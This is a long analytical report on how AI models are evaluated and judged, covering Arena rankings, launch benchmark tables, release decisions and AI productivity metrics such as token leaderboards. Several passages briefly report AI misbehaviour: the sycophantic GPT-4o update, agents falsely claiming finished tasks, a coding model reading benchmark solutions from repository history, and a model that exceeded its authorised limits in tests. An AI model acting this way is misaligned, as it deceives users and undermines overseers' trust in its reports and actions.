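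The developers that Arena ranks are also among its main customers. When LMArena (2026) announced a funding round in January, it said that it earned its revenue from evaluation services for AI laboratories and other companies, and that it worked with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* also names Microsoft as a customer. The paid service began in September 2025 and gives customers detailed analysis based on the site's users. By December its revenue was running at $30 million a year. The Next Web (2026) put the rate at $100 million by June 2026, although customers pay for what they use, so the revenue may not recur. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports the latest funding round, in October.

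None of this shows that a customer can buy a better rank. Arena has published its ranking software and some of its data, so outsiders can check parts of the calculation, but not the private tests whose results Arena gives only to the developer. The paid service helps developers learn what Arena's users like, which may improve both their products and their rank. Arena has an interest in keeping these customers, and its rules on private testing are more generous to them than its critics wanted.

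### Where preference is a good measure

For some work, the user's preference is most of what matters. If someone asks for a wedding speech, the version they like better is usually the better one for them. Even where correctness matters, a right answer is of little use to a reader who can't follow it, and a benchmark that checks only the final answer would not detect this problem.

Chiang and colleagues also argue that an answer key is sometimes impossible to write, and that fixed tests become contaminated over time. Arena's users write new requests every day, so a model is much less likely to have seen the answers. In slides presenting their study, Singh and colleagues agree that large-scale evaluation by users can be valuable if done well.

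Votes are stronger evidence of correctness when users can check whether the result works. A person who asked for a web page with a booking form can open it and press the buttons, though they could miss hidden faults such as a security hole. Arena has separate leaderboards for code, for several professions, and for especially demanding requests, which make up 5.5% of the total. People who write such demanding requests may know enough to judge the answers, but Arena selects the requests and does not test the voters' knowledge.

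In June 2026 Arena started a leaderboard for agents that relies less on votes. It counts signs of success or failure in people's actual sessions, such as whether they download the file the agent produces, ask it to try again or express disapproval. These signs come from people trying to get something done, so they may reflect usefulness better than a quick choice between two answers. But a download doesn't guarantee that the work is correct, because the user may not have noticed a wrong formula in a spreadsheet.

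Arena's new "steerability" score initially rewarded mistakes, because it counted how often a model fixed an error right after a user corrected it. A model could earn credit only after making an error, so making more errors gave it more chances. Arena changed the score on 30 September 2026 to count every turn it could judge. In October it added an index of agents' failures that includes falsely claiming to have finished a task, which a user might otherwise have rewarded with a vote.

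## Judging launch scores and release decisions

Many buyers first see a model's benchmark scores on a launch page, where the developer compares it with its own older models and with rivals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) has a table of nine benchmarks near the top. GPT-5.5 beats Opus 4.7 on all seven for which OpenAI gives both scores. In a longer table at the bottom of the page, a Claude model appears in 22 of the 37 rows and is ahead of GPT-5.5 in nine.

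OpenAI published the comparisons it lost, but where fewer people would look. Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 by 5.7 points on one of them, SWE-Bench Pro. *GPT-5.5 capabilities and reactions* relays a suggestion from the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI played this benchmark down because GPT-5.5 did badly on it. OpenAI may also have distrusted the benchmark, since it attached a warning to the scores and found three months later that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

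### Who ran the test, and how

Launch tables often combine scores from several companies. In Anthropic's table for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April, Mythos led in 17 of 18 rows. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) points out that Anthropic ran Mythos with its own software and took the rivals' scores from their publications, without independent verification.

Four rows from OpenAI's longer table show what can complicate a comparison:

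| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 58.6% | 64.3% | Both companies warn of memorisation |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.7% | 69.4% | Anthropic tested with thinking switched off |
| GDPval | 84.9% | 80.3% | A tie with a human counts as a win |
| CyberGym | 81.8% | 73.1% | Anthropic tried to limit this ability in training |

Terminal-Bench tests how well models complete tasks on a command line. Anthropic states in the footnotes to *Claude Opus 4.7* that it ran this test with "thinking disabled", so the model did not reason at length before acting. OpenAI ran its own models with reasoning effort set to "xhigh" (extra high). If OpenAI took Opus 4.7's score of 69.4% from Anthropic, the 13-point gap between that score and GPT-5.5's 82.7% is between a model that was reasoning hard and one that was not. The coding tool Cline also got 82.7% for GPT-5.5,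 so OpenAI's score is probably sound even if the comparison with Opus 4.7 is not.

GDPval compares AI-written work from 44 occupations with human work. In OpenAI's table, Opus 4.7 scores below even the older GPT-5.4, which got 83.0%. But in GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis, Opus 4.7 scored well above GPT-5.4, with 1,753 points to 1,674.

How ties are counted can also change which model scores higher. GPT-5.5's total of wins and ties was 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4's, but *GPT-5.5 capabilities and reactions* notes that its score was lower if a tie counts as half a win. For both to be true, ties must have risen by more than 3.8 points, so GPT-5.5 won outright less often than GPT-5.4.

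An agent's score also depends on its scaffold (or harness), the software that gives the model instructions and tools and carries out its commands. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, reports in its newsletter post *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. The gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro is about half of that 11-point difference. The benchmarks differ, but a gap of that size could easily come from the scaffold.

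Testing every model with the same scaffold makes the comparison fairer, but a product such as Claude Code gives a better idea of what a model can do with software built for it. A developer can also keep adjusting the scaffold to raise the score, which may do little for customers who use different software. A deployer should give most weight to scores obtained with the product it plans to use.

Anthropic's CyberGym footnote shows how much harness settings can affect a score. Anthropic originally reported 66.6 for Opus 4.6 on this cybersecurity benchmark, but the score rose to 73.8 after it changed the settings to draw out more of the model's ability. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1, which is slightly worse than the new figure but would have looked like a clear improvement over the old one. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, since it made the new model look less impressive.

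Scores on simpler tests are more stable. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions, and developers' scores on it match those from independent runs. When Epoch tried different prompts and settings with one open model, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance could explain that spread.

An open model's score depends heavily on which company hosts it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that in Epoch's tests, GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers, so some of the difference reflects unreliable service that customers of the low-scoring hosts would also have experienced.

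Developers sometimes leave out part of a benchmark. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that 484 tasks work on Epoch's own computers. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could correspond to between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on how the model would have done on the missing 23. That difference can change the order of two models with close scores, but it hardly matters to a buyer choosing between a model that scores 50% and one that scores 70%.

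Settings can also change after launch. Before Opus 4.7 came out, users complained that Claude had got worse, and a senior director at the chip maker AMD wrote that it "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Some suspected Anthropic of scaling the model back to save computing power for Mythos. Anthropic denied making any changes for that purpose, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). The company raised the default reasoning effort in Claude Code with Opus 4.7. A launch score covers one version of a model at one setting, so a buyer needs to test again when either changes.

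Outsiders can reproduce some launch scores. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reports that it matched OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4 by running the model in Codex. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported the results honestly, but any faults in the tests would affect the reproduced score too.

### Scores with a memorisation warning

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) criticises AI companies that find signs of memorisation, mention them in footnotes and report the scores anyway. The launch pages for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 support this criticism.

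In its footnote on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version, Anthropic says its "memorization screens flag a subset of problems", but that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 "holds" when those problems are excluded. Opus 4.7 led by 10.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro, according to the scores in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that Anthropic did not identify the flagged problems or give a score without them. The footnote also doesn't help anyone comparing Opus 4.7 with another company's model.

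OpenAI put an asterisk next to SWE-Bench Pro and explained that labs had noticed evidence of memorisation on it. This is a warning about the benchmark, but OpenAI did not disclose whether GPT-5.5 had memorised any of the tasks.

Anthropic had given more detail for Mythos Preview two weeks earlier. According to a summary of its technical report, titled *SWE-bench*, Anthropic removed every problem that any of the compared models seemed to have memorised. At the main threshold, this excluded 8% to 15% of the problems and reduced Mythos's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The original lead on SWE-Bench Pro was 24.4 points, so about 21 would remain. Memorisation that the screens can detect therefore explains little of that lead.

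If the same 8% to 15% of problems were suspect for Opus 4.7, and it had solved all of them, its score on the rest of SWE-Bench Pro would be between 58.0% and 61.2%, instead of 64.3%. In this worst case, the correction is about as large as its lead over GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's score would need the same correction, and nobody has published the figures for it, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was as good.

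### Benchmarks that outsiders cannot run

Ganhotra also complains about companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no scores for other companies' models. Ganhotra writes that OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it built or checked the benchmark. That is nearly right, though OpenAI did describe the tasks on its launch page as long coding jobs and estimated that the median one would take a person 20 hours. It did not publish how many tasks there are, where they came from or how they are graded.

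GPT-5.5 scored 4.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 on Expert-SWE but only 0.9 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a difference of about seven tasks out of 731. The new model may be better mainly at long jobs, which Expert-SWE was designed to test. OpenAI could also have had several internal benchmarks and reported the one that made the model look best. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

The launch tables often lack rivals' scores, as heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* also points out. Thirteen of the 37 rows have none. Sometimes there is a good reason. On Tau2-bench Telecom, a customer service test, OpenAI left out other labs' results because those labs had adjusted the prompts and it had not, so including them would have been misleading.

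Anthropic used its internal coding benchmark for a narrower purpose, to show that Opus 4.7 does more with fewer tokens than Opus 4.6. It plotted each model's scores against the number of tokens used. It cautioned that the test involves no conversation with a user, so token use may differ in interactive work, and it advised customers to measure their own.

The same launch page includes 28 endorsements from early users, many of which cite private tests. One company reports that Opus 4.7 "lifted resolution by 13%" on its set of 93 coding tasks. That could mean a gain of 13 percentage points, which is about 12 more tasks. It could also mean 13% more tasks than Opus 4.6 solved, which would be a smaller gain.

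Cursor makes a code editor, sells a coding model called Composer, and runs its own benchmark, CursorBench. Ganhotra reports that Cursor featured CursorBench scores prominently when it launched Composer 2.5 in May 2026. Epoch AI describes the tasks as ambiguous, multi-file jobs from real Cursor sessions. Buyers learn more from CursorBench than from Expert-SWE because Cursor publishes a leaderboard that covers many models and lists the cost and number of tokens per task. But Epoch copies the scores from Cursor and does not run the tests itself.

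Private tasks are less prone to contamination, and a company can choose ones that resemble its customers' work. These are good reasons to use private benchmarks for deciding what to improve. But when a company uses a private benchmark to sell a model, buyers have to trust that it chose the tasks fairly and graded them correctly.

### A launch has a date

Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out within 16 days of one another. A developer that delays a release can estimate roughly what it stands to lose when a rival launches, but it can't tell whether its model has an undiscovered fault or when that fault would appear.

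Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its finished model has a serious fault, and that another week of testing would find such a fault half the time. If released, the fault would cost the developer $30 million and its customers $60 million. (These numbers are invented.) The extra week prevents an expected loss of

0.2 × 0.5 × $30 million = $3 million

for the developer and $6 million for its customers. If launching a week later loses $5 million in sales, the developer does better to launch now, although the week of testing would be worth $9 million to everyone together. If it does test for a week and finds nothing, the chance of a fault drops to about 11%, and another week is worth even less.

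The example leaves out the possibility that customers would pay more for a well-tested model, or leave a company that had let them down before. Either would make waiting more attractive. But customers would need to know which model had been tested well, and that is hardest to tell around launch. Epoch found that hosting companies serve new models less reliably than established ones, so independent tests are more likely to go wrong in the first weeks.

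By the time someone finds a mistake in a launch score, the publicity may be over. In one case that The Decoder describes, IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench and attracted a lot of attention in its first few days. A developer then discovered that the model had apparently read the solutions in the projects' later history, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on some SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

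Launches that follow each other closely are consistent with a race, but they don't prove that anyone cut testing short. OpenAI writes that nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 before its release. The Financial Times published more direct evidence in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that staff and outside testers now had days to evaluate new models, down from months. OpenAI attributed the shorter time to more efficient evaluations, partly through automation, and did not accept that testing had become less thorough. The report covered tests for dangerous abilities, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI also spent less time checking for ordinary mistakes.

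### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, even though some of its own testers had noticed that something was wrong. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

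OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked like an improvement but together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

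Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence on how well the model worked for users:

- **Offline tests** on fixed sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new version.
- **Expert testers**, who spend time talking to each model before launch, were less happy. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

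None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. The company had to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions, and it went with the test results. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

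OpenAI doesn't mention a rival or a deadline in its account, so the account is only weak evidence that competition caused the mistake. But a company would have little reason to volunteer that it had rushed. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to investigate the testers' doubts. A longer trial that asked users the same question might well have produced the same answer, because users liked the agreeable replies.

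The account also shows that OpenAI had tested for hallucination and deception but used the results mostly to track progress, not to block launches. After the withdrawal, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a release, even if the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions and user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, consider an early trial for volunteers, give more weight to hands-on testing, and publish the known limitations of each update.

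### When companies hold a model back

Companies sometimes hold back a model that is ready to sell, even when they face competition. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, because of what hackers might do with it. Anthropic then launched Opus 4.7 and openly said it was less capable than Mythos Preview.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the same month that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).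 He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful.

Anthropic's own policy is evidence on the other side. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February the company revised its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new rules, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, which makes a close rival an explicit reason to continue. Two months later Anthropic still restricted access to Mythos, but limiting who can use a finished model is a smaller sacrifice than pausing work on the next one.

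The decisions on Mythos, Astra and Muse were all about safety or security, so they are poor evidence that a company would delay a launch because its model gave too many wrong answers. If a model breaks into other people's computers, its developer could face lawsuits and government investigations. But a wrong figure in a spreadsheet usually harms the customer who relied on it, and the developer may never hear about it.

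The GPT-4o update comes closer, but OpenAI withdrew it only after release, and its fault was obvious to anyone who talked to it for long. GPT-5.5 gives some idea of what happened to the promise about hallucination. Live in the Future put its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience at nearly nine in ten, but OpenAI's 37-row launch table includes no hallucination rate. OpenAI may have an internal limit on hallucination, but a buyer can't learn from the launch page what it is or how close GPT-5.5 came to it.

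## Reading a productivity claim

Managers and investors usually judge what a company has gained from buying an AI system by how much employees use the system, how much code it writes, and how much more the company produces. Like a benchmark with lenient tests, most of these figures count work before anyone knows whether it is correct, and several go up when the work is wrong.

### What a mistake does to each figure

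Suppose a software team wants one new feature, in a week when its members also write 300 lines of other code themselves. An AI agent uses 2 million tokens and writes the feature in 200 lines, and it works. Now suppose instead that customers find a fault after the release. The team merges a revert, which is a pull request that undoes an earlier one. The agent uses another 3 million tokens to write a correct version in 250 lines, and the team sends out the revert and the new version together. (These numbers are invented.)

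| | Right first time | Wrong, then repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 2 million | 5 million |
| Share of new code written by AI | 40% | 60% |
| Pull requests for the feature | 1 | 3 |
| Releases | 1 | 2 |
| Working features | 1 | 1 |

The mistake raises every figure except the number of working features.

Customer use is more likely to fall after a mistake, because people who hit the fault may give up on the product. But a customer who retries a failed booking three times adds to the usage count, and employees whose company chose the software can't easily stop using it. Profit falls by the cost of the repair and of any lost customers, but it doesn't include losses that customers bear themselves.

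Mistakes therefore do more harm to figures closer to profit, but it is harder to tell how much AI affected those figures. Profit also depends on prices, competitors and the economy, and a mistake may take months to affect it, whereas a token count is available for every employee on the same day. Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) reports that Amazon gave much the same reason for relying on token use and counts of code changes, saying that long-term outcomes can arrive late and are difficult to isolate.

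### The token leaderboards of 2026

In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a Meta employee had built a ranking of colleagues by the number of tokens they used. The employee called it Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude. It used company data on more than 85,000 people, listed the top 250, and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" and "Session Immortal". The ranking did not measure what anyone had made with the tokens.

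Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. Engineers at Meta told Gergely Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, that the people with the highest totals produced throwaway work, and that anyone could see this in their prompt logs. One engineer blamed careless AI-written code for some of the company's outages. These accounts are anonymous and don't establish how much of the total was padding.

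Meta's employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. Accounts differ on how many the top user consumed. Munis and The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* both write that this person "averaged" 281 billion tokens, but neither explains what the average is over. SemiAnalysis treats roughly 280 billion as the person's total for the 30 days. Orosz reprints a long extract from The Information's report, but it contains no figure for the top user.

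The 281 billion tokens are very probably a 30-day total, not a daily average. A daily average of 281 billion would add up to 8.4 trillion over 30 days, or 14% of the tokens used by the whole company. A total of 281 billion is about 0.5%, which is still 400 times what the average employee used. A total also fits the only comparable figure, Munis's report that OpenAI's heaviest user got through 210 billion tokens in a week. It matches Munis's own estimate that Meta's top user could have cost the company more than $1.4 million, which is the price of 281 billion tokens at $5 per million.

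At that price, the tokens would have cost about $300 million in total. Orosz estimates $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, and thinks the bill could still have exceeded $100 million after discounts. None of these estimates is Meta's actual bill.

The ranking disappeared two days after the report. A notice in its place gave the reason that its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without being asked. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) attributes the closure to concern about rewarding consumption instead of impact. That concern may have played a part, but it wasn't the reason given in the notice. Meta had a separate official dashboard of token use for software engineers, so the closure is weak evidence that the company had turned against counting tokens.

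Employees also created Amazon's ranking, KiroRank, which scored people on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI coding platform. At the time, Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* relays a Financial Times report that staff used MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating agents, to run unnecessary tasks. Amazon told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but one employee told the newspaper that managers were looking at the counts anyway.

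Amazon shut KiroRank down on 29 May, explaining that it had been a trial version that only some employees used (Fortune, 2026). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI". He thought the ranking had been well meant but had created extra costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. An internal announcement said the project had ended because it had achieved its goal of spreading AI use. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) reports that several employees believed Amazon had closed it because it was easy to game. Both reasons could be true, since a ranking can lead people to try a tool and then to use it wastefully.

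Some people padded their totals without caring about the rankings. A Microsoft engineer told Orosz that they had asked AI questions the documentation already answered and had it build features they never meant to use. The engineer was new to the company and afraid of seeming to use too little AI. At Salesforce, a tool on each developer's computer showed a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Developers could also look up their colleagues' spending, and many aimed for slightly more than the average. If everyone does this, the average keeps rising regardless of what the work requires.

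Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, described in the first section, predicts that even a small bonus will pull effort towards the measured task. Most of these companies offered no bonus for using tokens, but employees still put effort into raising their token counts because they suspected a manager might look at them.

### The case for usage targets

Usage targets have a reasonable defence. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, found Amazon's token race unhealthy, but he told Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. A developer who tried a weak coding assistant two years ago may not know what current ones can do. Scott Wu, the head of Cognition, calls ranking by tokens "directionally correct" in Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*, though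 he would prefer to rank people by what they produce. Cognition sells an AI coding agent, so it benefits when companies use more AI.

DORA, a Google research programme on how software teams perform, accepts part of this defence. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, Conaway (2026) writes for DORA that a team can't benefit from AI without using it, and that a ranking can encourage hesitant developers to experiment. In DORA's survey, about 30% of developers trusted AI's output little or not at all. Token counts can also show who has found a good way of working that others could copy.

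Conaway still thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. He calls the token count a vanity metric, because it measures what goes into the work and is very easy to inflate. Competition can also lead people to keep their best prompts to themselves, which defeats the purpose of finding experts. DORA holds that company-wide totals are meaningless and individual scores are harmful. Conaway suggests looking at token use by team, application or purpose, and judging AI by the software delivery measures a company already has.

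Shopify, which runs software for online shops, shows that a company can publish token use without encouraging as much waste. In 2025 it had one of the first token leaderboards, which it later renamed a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the biggest spenders what they are building, so anyone who padded their total would have to explain it to him. The company also cuts off a person's access when their spending jumps within a day, and they can renew it if the jump was deliberate. Orosz reports that this has caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's systems.

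Many companies still use token counts to judge results. In a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 58% of respondents said their organisation measured AI's impact by token use, while 57% considered this ineffective and 19% effective. Ankit Jain, a company founder whom LeadDev interviewed, thinks companies went wrong by managing performance with a measure meant to get people started. That seems right. Token counts are fairly informative for finding people who have never used the tool, since they can't have produced anything with it, but among people who do use it, the counts can't distinguish hard work from waste.

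Amazon made the strongest case for usage figures in guidelines it published on 27 October 2026. It claims that token use and AI adoption have correlated well with the results it cares about, and that leaders expect this to continue for some time. But it also calls the figures "deeply flawed" and warns that treating them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated.

The correlation may well exist, but it doesn't show that using more tokens causes better results. Good engineers may use more AI, and a team with more to build needs more tokens. A correlation can also weaken once people try to raise the number, as Amazon saw with KiroRank. The guidelines partly address this. In them, according to Human Resources Director, Amazon tells managers to find out why the tools don't help the teams that use AI least, and to check whether the heaviest users deliver correspondingly more.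 An engineer whose work doesn't benefit from current AI should document why, which Amazon treats as a useful finding. Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive* reports that Marc Brooker, a senior engineer at Amazon's cloud business, prefers a measure he calls "feature velocity", which covers product launches and successful changes to live systems.

### How much of the code AI writes

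AI companies often report the share of their own code that AI writes. Google has put its share of new code at 75%. In May 2025 the figure was just over 30%, and Jacobs's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* describes it as the share of code that AI suggested and developers accepted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

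Both companies sell coding models and produced these figures themselves. Even if the figures are exactly right, they measure the share of code that AI writes, not how much useful work gets done. An 80% share could mean that people write as much code as before and Claude adds four times that amount, or that the total is unchanged and people write a fifth of what they used to.

The share also depends on how long the code is, so a model that wrote wordier code would raise the share without doing any more work. In a study of one company described below, the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for other pull requests. If AI and people each did half of the tasks with changes of those lengths, AI would write 62% of the lines. By the same calculation, an 80% share of the lines would correspond to about 71% of the tasks.

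A code change normally has to pass review before it is merged, so how strongly merging indicates correctness depends on the review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests in each quarter. By the end of the period, 17% of the pull requests contained traces of AI use. Formal review by another person was typically less common for these than for the others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap vanished when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it.

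Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, on AI-written and other pull requests alike. The researchers think reviewers are paying less attention, but changes may also have become longer without needing more discussion. The study covers public code, and Anthropic and Google may review their internal code more carefully.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a more ambitious figure from its index of AI-led research. It said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution.

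This is a good reason for caution, but a general bias in Claude's own favor can't easily explain the rise. If the models had wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the work that people led, the February figure would also have been about 10%. The bias would have to have grown since then. That could happen if Anthropic changed the rating model, or if Claude now writes more of the plans and reports that the ratings are based on, which would make its role look larger. People could check this by rating a random sample of the work without seeing the models' ratings.

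Even with human raters, the index would still measure who led the work, so a research project that Claude led to a wrong conclusion would raise it as much as one that Claude led to a right conclusion.

### Twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a company that had set them a "2x" target. The number of pull requests rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Developers merged about the same proportion as before, and the proportion that were reverts was also stable. AI-written pull requests got merged as often as others, even though they were larger.

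Because the company doubled its output, its stable revert rate means about twice as many reverts, even though it looks at first like no loss of quality. If a company has 1,000 pull requests a month and 5% of them are reverts, it undoes 50 changes. It undoes about 105 if it has 2,090 pull requests and the same rate. Each of those faults may have interrupted someone's work or reached a customer, so the number of reverts matters as well as the rate.

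The increase in this study was smaller. He and colleagues estimate that each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026. In the example, that would be 1,800 pull requests and 70 reverts, a revert rate of 3.9%. On this evidence, faults that the company noticed and undid grew more slowly than output, which is a point in favour of the 2x target.

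The increase in pull requests would be stronger evidence if the company had kept checking them as carefully as before. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were 209 after it. Among these, the number that no person had reviewed rose about sixfold, from 11 to about 67.

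He and colleagues caution that the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once review becomes lenient or automated. The revert rate is also limited, because it misses faults that developers fixed with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and any that nobody had found by the time the study ended.

When people did review AI-written code, it took them longer. The researchers compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. So the company kept up with the extra code mainly by merging more of it without human review, rather than by speeding up review.

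The study also finds that AI-written pull requests are less likely to be reverts, which means that developers seldom label a pull request as AI-written when its purpose is to undo an earlier change. This doesn't show that AI's code needs undoing less often.

### Felt and measured speed

Companies also report how many hours AI saves, and usually get the number by asking people. Rogelberg cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 employees, in which 42% reported that regular AI use saved them about a working day each week. METR has tested how well such impressions match measured time.

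In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR's researchers ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Random assignment prevented them from reserving AI for easy tasks, which would have made it look faster than it was.

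The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. AI had actually increased the time they needed by 19%, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

One possible reason is that watching an agent work is less tiring than writing code, so the time seems shorter. People misjudged whether AI had helped at all. The employees surveyed about hours saved could have made the same mistake, although they were doing other kinds of work with newer tools.

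The slowdown is out of date. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and described it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the original trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new participants needed an estimated 4% less. The margins of error run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both include zero.

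METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and these were presumably tasks on which AI would have helped a lot. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took. METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't tell from its data by how much.

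In August 2025 METR also looked at what was left to do after an agent had finished. It gave 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's work passed the developers' tests, which the agent could not see, 38% of the time. METR's staff then inspected 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the projects' tests had missed.

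METR's later study with maintainers, covered above, found the same kind of gap with more patches and better models. The earlier study also estimates how long the pull requests would take to fix. METR's staff thought a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing pull requests ready to merge, and an average of 42 minutes each across all 15, which works out to about 48 minutes for each of the 11 that failed.

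The tasks had taken people 78 minutes, so fixing the agent's work would still take 36 minutes less on average than starting from nothing. To save any time, a developer would have to write the instructions, wait for the agent and understand its code within those 36 minutes, so it is easy to see how the developers in the trial ended up slower. METR calls the repair times very rough, and the projects have unusually strict standards. The saving could be much larger for a throwaway script that needs no documentation. But a company that counted each passing pull request as 78 minutes saved would overstate the gain by at least 26 minutes.

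### Releases, customers and profit

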